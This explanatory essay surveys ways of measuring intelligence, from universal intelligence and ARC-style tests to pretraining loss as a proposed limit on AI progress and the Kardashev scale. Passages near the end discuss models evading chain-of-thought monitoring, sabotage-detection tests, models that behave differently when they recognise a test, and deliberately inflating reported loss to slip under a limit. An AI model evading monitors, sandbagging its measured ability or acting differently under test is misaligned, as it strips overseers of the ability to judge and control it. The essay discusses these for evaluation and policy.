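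Dominance let us rank agents on a short list of abilities without weights, but it cannot rank them across all computable environments, where Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other. For every agent, including one that does nothing, there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish any departure from it. Ranking agents across all environments therefore requires weights, and nobody has found a neutral way to set them. Prediction is less exposed to this problem because changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

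Universal intelligence is probably more useful as a theory of a perfect agent than as a way to measure real ones. Legg and Hutter contributed to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI. The report places universal AI at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence, but it describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

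### Rating tasks by what they demand

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Cambridge and Valencia, has spent much of his career on universal psychometrics, the attempt to measure people, other animals and machines by common methods. In a Cambridge Blog post about his book *The Measure of All Minds*, he argues that intelligence is a collection of different features and has no gold standard. He adds that "human-level" is becoming harder to define, partly because technology strengthens some human abilities and weakens others.

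Hernández-Orallo's C-test, first published in 1998, consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, except that a computer generates them. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) explains that the difficulty of a series depends on the length of the program that generates it plus the logarithm of the program's running time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), this can be computed. Each series must also have only one reasonable continuation. The test excludes a, b, b, c, c, for example, because the next letter is c if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

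He also helped to develop ADeLe, a system that rates tasks on 18 scales, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences. For each scale, experts wrote a rubric for judging how much of the ability a task demands. Testers then record how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. The results form a profile of the model, which testers can compare with the demands of a new task. A model that copes with difficult reasoning but knows little chemistry should fail a chemistry question even if the reasoning is easy.

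The ADeLe Team tried this with 15 models, the best of which were from the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. It tested the predictions on pairs of questions from kinds of task left out of the analysis. Each pair had one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong. The predictions gave the first a higher chance of success 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The team also compared what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their questions demanded, and found no overlap in nine of them.

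Defining the abilities in advance avoids a weakness of factor analysis, which can detect only abilities that vary within the group tested. If every model in a generation uses perfect grammar, grammar won't appear in the results because it explains none of the differences between them. An ADeLe level, by contrast, should stay the same when new models arrive.

ADeLe still depends on people, although it doesn't rank models against a human norm group. One of its scales, Volume, represents how long a task would take a person, much like METR's time horizon. Its rubrics draw on established theories of cognition and mental testing, which psychologists developed mainly by studying people. The rubrics also don't guarantee equal steps between levels, so the levels may form only an ordinal scale.

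### Keeping human knowledge in on purpose

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill alone. With enough training data or built-in rules, developers can make a program good at almost any single task, even if it can't learn another. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which is roughly the difficulty of the new tasks a system masters, divided by the knowledge it started with plus the experience it needed. Suppose two systems start with similar knowledge, and one reaches 90 per cent on an unfamiliar puzzle after 10 examples while the other needs 10 million. They have the same skill at the puzzle, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

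Chollet's definition of intelligence includes human knowledge. People have some basic ideas from birth or early childhood, such as that objects persist, that other creatures have goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes work. Chollet proposed testing machines on tasks that require only these ideas, so that neither people nor machines gain from knowledge the other lacks. He also doubted that any intelligence is general in an absolute sense. Human intelligence suits the kinds of problem people face, and he thought test designers should state that range instead of claiming to cover everything.

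This is somewhat like choosing a reference machine. Human knowledge determines what counts as simple, as Chollet says. His ARC puzzles apply the idea by showing a few pairs of coloured grids, from which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Hernández-Orallo objects that the puzzles don't use the formal theory. People designed most of them by hand and calibrated their difficulty on human performance, and AI already scores near the maximum on several versions.

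### SuperARC

A group led by Hector Zenil at King's College London tried to remove human knowledge altogether. Their test, SuperARC, rests on the idea that to understand some data is to find a short program that reproduces it. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would generate each. A model could simply print the sequence, list the positions of the ones, or find a real rule. The score is

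φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that correctly give a rule, list positions and print the sequence. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher if the answers are more compressed. ChatGPT-4.5 listed positions every time, with a δ of 0.419, and so scored 0.042. That was the best result among 28 language models.

King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (April 2025) announced the first results, for versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and others. The 2026 article in *Nature Communications* added ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, which all scored zero. The researchers concluded that newer models had become worse at abstraction while improving on human-centred tests. Their own method, which searches a large collection of tiny programs, scores a perfect 1 by design. None of the models tested is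 among the best of December 2026.

Gary Marcus welcomed the results as support for his view that language models are not moving towards real intelligence. Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences without ensuring that each has only one reasonable continuation, and that it treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. Models did much better on sequences of whole numbers, but SuperARC attributes this to memory and leaves those sequences out of the main score. Hernández-Orallo is not surprised that models mostly print the sequence in such a narrow setting.

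The zeros are suspicious because copying a sequence counts as a correct answer, yet 15 of the 28 models were wrong on all 100. ChatGPT-5.2 can probably copy a short string of digits, so it may have tried to find a real rule and failed, or the wording of the request or the processing of the answers may have been at fault. The formula would give a higher score to a model that copies everything than to one that looks for patterns and makes mistakes. If a sequence has no pattern, printing it is the best possible answer, but it scores at most a hundredth of a point.

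SuperARC also can't show how far models are from human-level intelligence, because the researchers did not give it to people and do not necessarily expect people to do well on it. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil described superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible. By that definition, a machine could outperform everyone alive without being superintelligent. He also said that the case for pattern matching and more data was stronger than he first believed, though he credited recent AI proofs to systems that combine language models with symbolic tools.

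### Exams set by machines

The idea of letting AI set the exam, mentioned earlier as a way to continue the "Math IQ" ladder, comes from the essay *Measuring ASI*. People have always written tests for those they consider less able, such as children and animals, so a machine smarter than us should be able to write one for us. The essay originally required only that the AI write questions that experts cannot answer but whose answers they can check, and that it have the answer key.

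Hash functions can also produce such questions, as multiplying secret prime numbers does. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and for a good one, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Anyone can type a long random sentence, publish its hash and ask for the sentence. A cheap laptop could do the same, so it would count as superintelligent under the original conditions.

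A fourth condition, added to the essay in February 2026, requires that the AI be able to solve its own test without the answer key. One commenter suggested giving the test to a new copy of the same AI. This excludes the hash, because the copy would not know the sentence.

The early attempts failed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a 20-word sentence for people to reconstruct from its initials, its Scrabble score and the sum of its character codes, which again relied on a secret made up for the test. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that were supposed to follow a hidden rule, then found that the first word broke it.

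The repair leaves two problems. First, an AI with a data centre might factor a number that experts with laptops cannot, which would demonstrate computing power more than intelligence, so both sides need similar hardware. Second, a new copy of the same model may share its habits. If the model hashed the first phrase it came up with, a copy might well come up with the same one and recognise it by its hash. Requiring a different AI to solve the question, as mentioned earlier, is therefore safer.

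*What AI scores while we can still keep score* suggests that recent mathematical results, including the disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture, already meet the standard. These results show machines answering questions that people could not, although people had posed the Jacobian conjecture. The exam still depends on people to fail the questions and check the answers, so it could not include a question whose answer nobody can check.

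Manufactured questions can be good tests of the solver, though they are poor evidence about the setter. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, the examiner starts from a known pattern, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and shows the first few items. A small language model serves as the reference machine. If it assigns the shortest description of the pattern a probability of one in a billion (about 30 bits) and then takes 1,024 steps to produce the answer (another 10 bits), the difficulty is 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the search for a solution.

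In a trial with twelve models, success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The examiner could also certify questions across a range of about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model. A question's difficulty can therefore be calculated before anyone has solved it, which is not possible with a human baseline or a comparison between models.

This test still depends on people, because the reference machine learned from human writing. Another language model, trained on other texts, would assign different numbers of bits to the same questions. Hernández-Orallo considers bits a ratio scale, and they do have a zero and equal steps. But a 40-bit question has twice the bits of a 20-bit question and takes about a million times as much searching, so "twice as able" has a definite meaning only if we say whether we are counting bits or the amount of searching.

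## Text prediction as a yardstick, and limits on AI set relative to people

Hernández-Orallo's exam uses a language model's predictions to calculate how hard a question is. Developers can also measure the model itself by testing how well it predicts text it was not trained on. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed this test as a basis for limits on AI, and eight days later the company's leaders called for limits "relative to people". The test gives precise numbers, but it is much less clear where people would fall on the scale.

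### Prediction, perplexity and compression

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and developers can look up the probability it gave to the token that came next.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". As an invented example, suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 1/10, and then gives "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/20. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

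loss = (2.30 + 0.69 + 3.00) ÷ 3 = 2.00

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is about 7.4 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/5 would have a loss of 1.54 and a perplexity of 4.6. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the loss and calls it log-perplexity.

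A good predictor can also compress text, because it can give likely words short codes. If the next word is one of four, a code that gives each word the same length needs two bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 need only 1.75 bits on average. In general, the ideal code for a token of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long, so the average code length is the loss, converted into bits. A receiver who runs the same model can work out the codes and recover the text. Conversely, a compressor that uses three bits for a word implicitly gives it a probability of 1/8.

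Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that most other techniques make use of what this training produces. Intuitively, compression might require intelligence because a model predicting the answer at the end of a worked calculation gets a much lower loss by doing the calculation than by guessing from the digits that often appear in such places.

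### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data, because a model could memorise code it had trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises the losses OpenAI published. The other two columns of this table are calculated from those losses, and the last is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

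| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

A rise from 37 to 47 per cent looks modest for the difference between an early chatbot and a system that settles open problems. GPT-3.5 could compress a million tokens of OpenAI's code to about 1.43 million bits, and the model with a loss of 0.76 could compress them to about 1.10 million.

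Loss is a ratio scale for compression, because these bits have a true zero and can be added. That doesn't make it a ratio scale for intelligence, so a model with half the loss isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. No model can reach zero loss, because some code, such as a randomly generated password, is unpredictable. The lowest achievable loss, or floor, is unknown, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself names this as a difficulty. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 59 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.3.

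The loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the axis. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

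Models may reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one.

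The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that part of the change of pace is an artefact. OpenAI admits that its set of unseen code is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts that such problems explain the shape of the curve. The token change, at least, is a poor explanation because it happened long before the acceleration began in February 2026.

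The flat stretch before the acceleration is a bigger problem for loss as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the time horizon that METR measured for OpenAI's models rose from about five minutes to over six hours. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining. Raschka, however, finds it fascinating how well loss still correlates with how good models seem in practice.

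### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with the company's loss curve and a list of objections. He calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

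Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what it learned after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss therefore doesn't reliably rank finished models by ability, let alone measure the differences between them.

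This objection is only as good as the index. Anthropic adapted it from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once from a large table of models' scores.

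Suppose, for example, that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 73 per cent on the easier one and 27 per cent on the harder one. The formula puts X 10 points above the difficulty of the easier benchmark and 10 points below that of the harder one, so the benchmarks are 20 points apart. Model W took only the easier benchmark and scored 50 per cent, which puts it 10 points below X. Model Y took only the harder one and scored 73 per cent, which puts it 20 points above X. Y is therefore 30 points ahead of W, although they took no test in common.

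Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the predicted scores, so adding 1,000 to every value would fit the data equally well. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the absolute values are meaningless by themselves and compares the index to both an IQ test and Elo ratings. Elo is the closer comparison, because an ECI of 130, unlike an IQ of 130, is not defined relative to a norm group of people.

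The same lead on Epoch AI's index produces a larger difference in score on some benchmarks than on others. A gain of 15.5 points should raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 78 per cent on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, and from 50 per cent to about 96 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equivalence follows from the choice of a logistic curve, and another curve would space the models differently. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

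These caveats don't weaken Kaplan's objection to loss, because o3 would still be ahead of GPT-4.5 if the scores were spaced differently. The choice of benchmarks matters more. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index, Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores can't be directly compared with Epoch AI's public ones. Outsiders therefore can't check the AECI scores in detail. But few people who have used GPT-4o and o3 would dispute that o3 is much better at mathematics and programming, so the basic point doesn't depend on Anthropic's tests.

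### Why one laboratory's loss says little about another's

Kaplan also warned against comparing Anthropic's losses with OpenAI's, because each company tests its models on its own code. If one company's programmers write more repetitive code, its models will have lower losses without being any better. He thinks only the slopes of the curves can be compared.

A further problem is that loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. For example, if two models compress a 1,000-character file equally well, each with a total loss of 225, a model that splits the file into 250 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 300 has a loss of 0.75. In OpenAI's figures, a gap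 of that size separates GPT-4 from a model that produces major mathematics.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference, since both models then have a loss of 0.225 per character. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment isn't hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal. Larsen and colleagues also believe that a third party could quite easily build a shared test set. This problem looks solvable if the companies agree to let someone else run the test.

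### How well people predict text

People influence perplexity through the text a model has to predict. In OpenAI's test, the right answer is whatever appears in OpenAI's code. A program would run identically whether a variable was called "count" or "total", but a model gets a lower loss if it predicts the name the code uses. A model that could write better code than OpenAI's engineers would still have to predict their clumsy passages to score well. The same models might rank differently on medieval poetry. Choosing the text thus has much the same effect as choosing a reference machine for universal intelligence.

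However, a scale based on predicting human text can measure more than human ability. If a text gives the product of two large primes and then the primes, its author only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict them. Because a text can contain such puzzles by accident, a model can keep improving long after it predicts better than any person.

Language models surpassed people at predicting text early on. In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess an English text letter by letter and used their guesses to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with machines directly in two experiments. In one, people had to name the most likely next token. The other estimated their perplexity by having them judge the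 relative likelihood of pairs of tokens, since nobody can state a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens. In both experiments, people did consistently worse than even small models such as Ada, a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

The contest was somewhat unfair to people. Language models train almost entirely on predicting tokens, whereas people rarely practise it, and some tokens are odd fragments of words. With enough practice, people might overtake Ada. If so, the result reflects practice at an unusual game more than intelligence. Either way, Ada clearly could not do a researcher's work. Machines passed ordinary people on this scale about six years before they began to settle major mathematical problems, so passing people at text prediction is no guide to when machines become dangerous or useful.

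No one has published a human score on OpenAI's code. A human score would depend on whether the person had written the code, how long they had for each token, and how well they estimated small probabilities. Suppose two engineers both give the right token a probability of 80 per cent three-quarters of the time. On the remaining tokens, one gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 50 and the other gives it 1 in 1,000. Their losses are 1.15 and 1.89, although their best guesses are equally good. Human scores would probably be worse than GPT-3.5's 0.99, but they could differ more between two engineers than OpenAI's published scores differ between GPT-3.5 and its best models.

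### A limit relative to people

According to Constantin, the statement of 30 November by Altman and Brockman rests on two principles. The first is that limits on how capable superintelligence is relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. The statement backs perplexity as the measure of progress, but it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

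"How far" suggests a distance on a scale, and perplexity does not provide one. If the starting point is people's skill at predicting tokens, every leading model passed it years ago, as did some models too weak to threaten anyone. The starting point also cannot be the loss at which models match people at research or programming, because there is no single such loss. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but very different abilities. Pachocki (2026) had acknowledged the underlying difficulty nearly three months earlier in *An Alien Mind*, writing that the intelligence produced by deep learning is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that a system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything.

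The call for a limit relative to people makes more sense if it refers to people's ability to understand and control AI. Speed limits near schools work in a similar way. Lawmakers chose them based on how quickly drivers can react and what a child can survive, not on how fast people can run. The limits are in kilometres per hour, a unit that isn't based on people, but facts about people determine which speed is acceptable. Those facts matter just as much now, even though cars outran people more than a century ago and can travel at 300 kilometres an hour.

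OpenAI's proposals can be read this way. According to Constantin, the statement proposes that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki wants developers to stay below a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

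A falling perplexity may also be a warning that more of a model's ability lies where chain-of-thought monitoring cannot detect it, which is a better reason to use perplexity for this purpose than its supposed resemblance to an IQ. Written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news, so perplexity reflects what the model can do without it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says that better pretraining is making models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning, and names this as one cause of the declining reliability of chain-of-thought monitoring.

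Even so, a limit on loss alone would leave large gaps. Companies could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push them to do so, which he warns may be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for more reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. It could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

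Companies could also raise the loss on purpose. Larsen and colleagues note that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler versions exist. If a model with a true loss of 0.70 learned to give a certain 1 per cent of tokens a probability of one in a million whenever they were the right answer, its reported loss would rise to about 0.83. That is well above the level at which OpenAI's models began producing major mathematics, though the model would be hardly any worse at its work. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try to restore hidden abilities with extra training. They admit that what counts as cheating may sometimes be unclear, for example if a company stops training its models to predict the next token.

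A third gap comes from research that continues during a pause. If a company stops at a loss of 0.76 for a year while its researchers keep improving their methods at a pace that would have lowered the loss by 0.156, the next model could jump almost straight to 0.60 when the limit loosens or someone steals the methods. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would prefer to limit progress in training methods too. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because a delay is worth having and companies can amend a flawed standard later. The policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman is less favourable, arguing in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that caps on computing power would work much better than limits on what models can do.

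Supporters and critics mostly agree that loss should not be the only measure. Pachocki himself refers to "perplexity and other measurements". The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan proposes tracking models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research, and that he suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of the work of building new models, and progress in monitoring them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

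The ability to evade monitoring is the closest of these to what a limit relative to people needs. In a simple test, testers would instruct a model to attempt 100 acts of sabotage and count how many its human overseers catch using their tools. If the overseers catch 95 attempts by one model and 60 by its successor, people's control has measurably weakened, even if both models surpass everyone at mathematics. If better tools raise the second figure to 95, there is a case for loosening the limit, as OpenAI's first principle allows. The testers don't need to measure how intelligent either model is or score people on the same scale.

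The human reference point in such a test would remain useful after machines surpass people, but the test could still give false reassurance. Overseers may catch every attempt the testers thought of but miss others. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests as their loss falls. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a pause. If he is right, a limit based on human control would be meaningful but very hard to lift responsibly.

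## Energy as the measure of a civilisation

The measures discussed so far rate a person or an AI system. The Kardashev scale rates a whole civilisation by its power, which is the energy it uses each second, in watts. It needs no norm group, test questions or graders, so it still works when machines outperform people. But it is much less clear how a civilisation's power relates to its intelligence.

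### A scale for radio astronomers

Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, introduced the scale in 1964 in *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations*. He wanted to know whether a civilisation could send large amounts of information across the Galaxy, and whether people could receive it with ordinary radio telescopes. He estimated that all human publications contained about 10¹⁴ bits, which a channel carrying a billion bits a second could transmit in a little over a day. Power was a harder problem, because a sender who doesn't know where the listeners are has to broadcast in every direction, and a listener twice as far away receives only a quarter of the power.

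Humanity could not broadcast on this scale in 1964, but a civilisation with far more power could. Kardashev therefore divided civilisations into three types. Nielsen (2014) quotes his definitions in full in *What Kardashev Really Said*. Type II and III civilisations would transmit, and Type I civilisations, like ours, would listen.

| Type | Description | Power | When humanity would reach it, at 1% growth a year |
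|---|---|---|---|
| I | Close to Earth's level in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² W | Already there, or nearly |
| II | Harnesses the energy of its own star | 4 × 10²⁶ W | After 3,200 years |
| III | Has energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ W | After 5,800 years |

The astronomer Valentin Ivanov, interviewed for Space.com's *The Kardashev scale*, thinks Kardashev chose these levels because they are easy to visualise. The dates come from compound growth. Type II has 10¹⁴ times the power of Type I, so growing from one to the other at 1 per cent a year takes ln(10¹⁴) ÷ ln(1.01), or about 3,240 years.

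Actual growth has been faster. People used about 4.9 × 10¹² watts in 1965 and use about 2 × 10¹³ now, an increase of 2.4 per cent a year. Kardashev later tried a rate of 4 per cent in a chapter for *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), edited by the astrophysicist S. A. Kaplan. At that rate, it would take 240 years for people to use more power than the Earth absorbs from sunlight, 800 to use more than the Sun produces, and 1,500 to use more than the whole Galaxy produces.

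Kardashev did not believe these dates, and concluded that exponential growth was "a transient phase". A civilisation can't expand faster than light, so the volume of space it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while growth of 4 per cent a year multiplies power use by ten every 59 years. Heat would become a problem much sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Kardashev cited a calculation that they could safely release only about 1 per cent as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Growth of 4 per cent a year would reach that limit in 125 years, after which energy-intensive industries would have to move into space.

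### Sagan's decimals and letters

In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out that the gaps between Kardashev's types were enormous, and suggested decimals to fill them. A civilisation with 10¹⁶ watts would be Type 1.0, one with 10¹⁷ watts would be Type 1.1, and so on. Later writers turned this into a formula:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

where *P* is the power in watts. For humanity's 2 × 10¹³ watts, the logarithm is 13.30, so *K* is 7.30 ÷ 10, or 0.73.

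At 0.73, humanity uses only 0.2 per cent of the 10¹⁶ watts that define Type 1.0, not nearly three-quarters. The scale is logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to *K*. Between 1800 and 2000, human power use grew about twentyfold, and *K* rose from 0.58 to 0.71.

Watts form a ratio scale, but *K* does not, because its zero is set by convention at one megawatt. If Sagan's scale had started at one watt, humanity would be at 1.33 instead of 0.73. Doubling *K* from 0.73 to 1.46 takes 20 million times the power.

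Sagan's change also created confusion about Type I. By Kardashev's figure, humanity passed Type I decades ago and now uses five times the required power. Nielsen complains that commentators keep saying we have not reached it. Some use Sagan's level, and others, such as the physicist Michio Kaku, require a Type I civilisation to use all the sunlight that strikes its planet. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) attributes Sagan's figure of 10¹⁶ watts to Kardashev.

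| Definition of Type I | Power required | Humanity's present power as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Kardashev (1964) | 4 × 10¹² W | 500% |
| Sagan (1973) | 10¹⁶ W | 0.2% |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 0.01% |

Both astronomers thought other things mattered besides energy. In his later chapter, Kardashev defined a civilisation by its ability to gather, analyse and use information. He said the main signs of its development were how much information it has and how fast that amount grows.

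Sagan proposed a second scale, which uses letters to rank civilisations by how much information they have. Type A has 10⁶ bits, about as much as one book, and each further letter means ten times more. He put what we have inherited from ancient Greece at C and Athens at its height at about E. He estimated that his own civilisation had 10¹⁴ bits and called it Type H, although by his rule H is 10¹³ bits and 10¹⁴ is the letter I. Combining the two scales, he described humanity as Type 0.7 H.

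The letters have proved harder to assign than the decimals. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) gives more recent estimates of between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ bits, which correspond to letters from M to T, depending on whether video and computer storage are counted as well as text. A two-hour film streamed at 5 million bits a second takes up as much space as 36,000 of Sagan's books, but few people would say it contains as much knowledge. As with text prediction, measuring bits on a ratio scale does not give a ratio scale of intelligence.

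### The efficiency objection

A 10-watt LED lamp gives about as much light as an old 60-watt bulb. A town that replaces its bulbs with LEDs therefore moves down the Kardashev scale, which measures power use, although it is just as well lit and has better technology. An advanced civilisation might likewise use less power than a primitive one because its technology is more efficient.

The savings can be very large, even for the task Kardashev had in mind. A sender who broadcasts in all directions needs about 10¹⁵ watts to reach a 100-metre radio telescope 1,000 light years away. If both sides have 300-metre antennas and point them at each other, 10⁷ watts is enough. Knowing where to aim and having better antennas cuts the power by a factor of 100 million, a difference of 0.8 on Sagan's scale.

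The astronomer Ćirković (2016) describes an extreme case based on Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, a civilisation whose citizens have uploaded their minds into tiny, extremely efficient computers. They could rebuild planets but have no wish to, and their computers give off too little heat for anyone to notice from another star. Such a civilisation could be far ahead of ours in science and still have a lower *K*.

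The American anthropologist Leslie White had allowed for efficiency two decades before Kardashev's paper. According to White's law, a culture advances as it harnesses more energy per person per year, or as its tools use that energy more efficiently. The law is usually written *C* = *E* × *T*, where *C* is cultural development, *E* is energy per person and *T* is the efficiency of the tools. In the town with new bulbs, the energy for lighting falls to a sixth and the efficiency rises sixfold, so their product stays the same.

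A lamp's efficiency is easy to measure, but there is no obvious way to compare it with a hospital's. White counted the goods and services that meet human needs. This makes his law a human-centred measure, unlike Kardashev's scale, and machines could distort it. Humanity uses about 2,400 watts per person. If a trillion copies of AI systems also counted as people, the same power would come to about 20 watts each.

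The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson divides power by mass instead of population. He argues that the energy flowing through each gram of a system shows how complex it is, and that it has risen over cosmic history from galaxies and stars to plants, animals and societies. Approximate values per kilogram show why the idea is attractive, and also why it can't be a measure of intelligence:

| System | Power per kilogram |
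|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 W |
| Human body | 1.4 W |
| Human brain | 14 W |
| Humanity, counting only the mass of people | About 50 W |
| Hair dryer | 3,000 W |

The result for a society also depends on what counts as part of it. Everything people have built, including roads and farmland, weighs an estimated 30 trillion tonnes. Including this mass lowers humanity's figure from 50 watts per kilogram to 0.0007, only a few times the Sun's.

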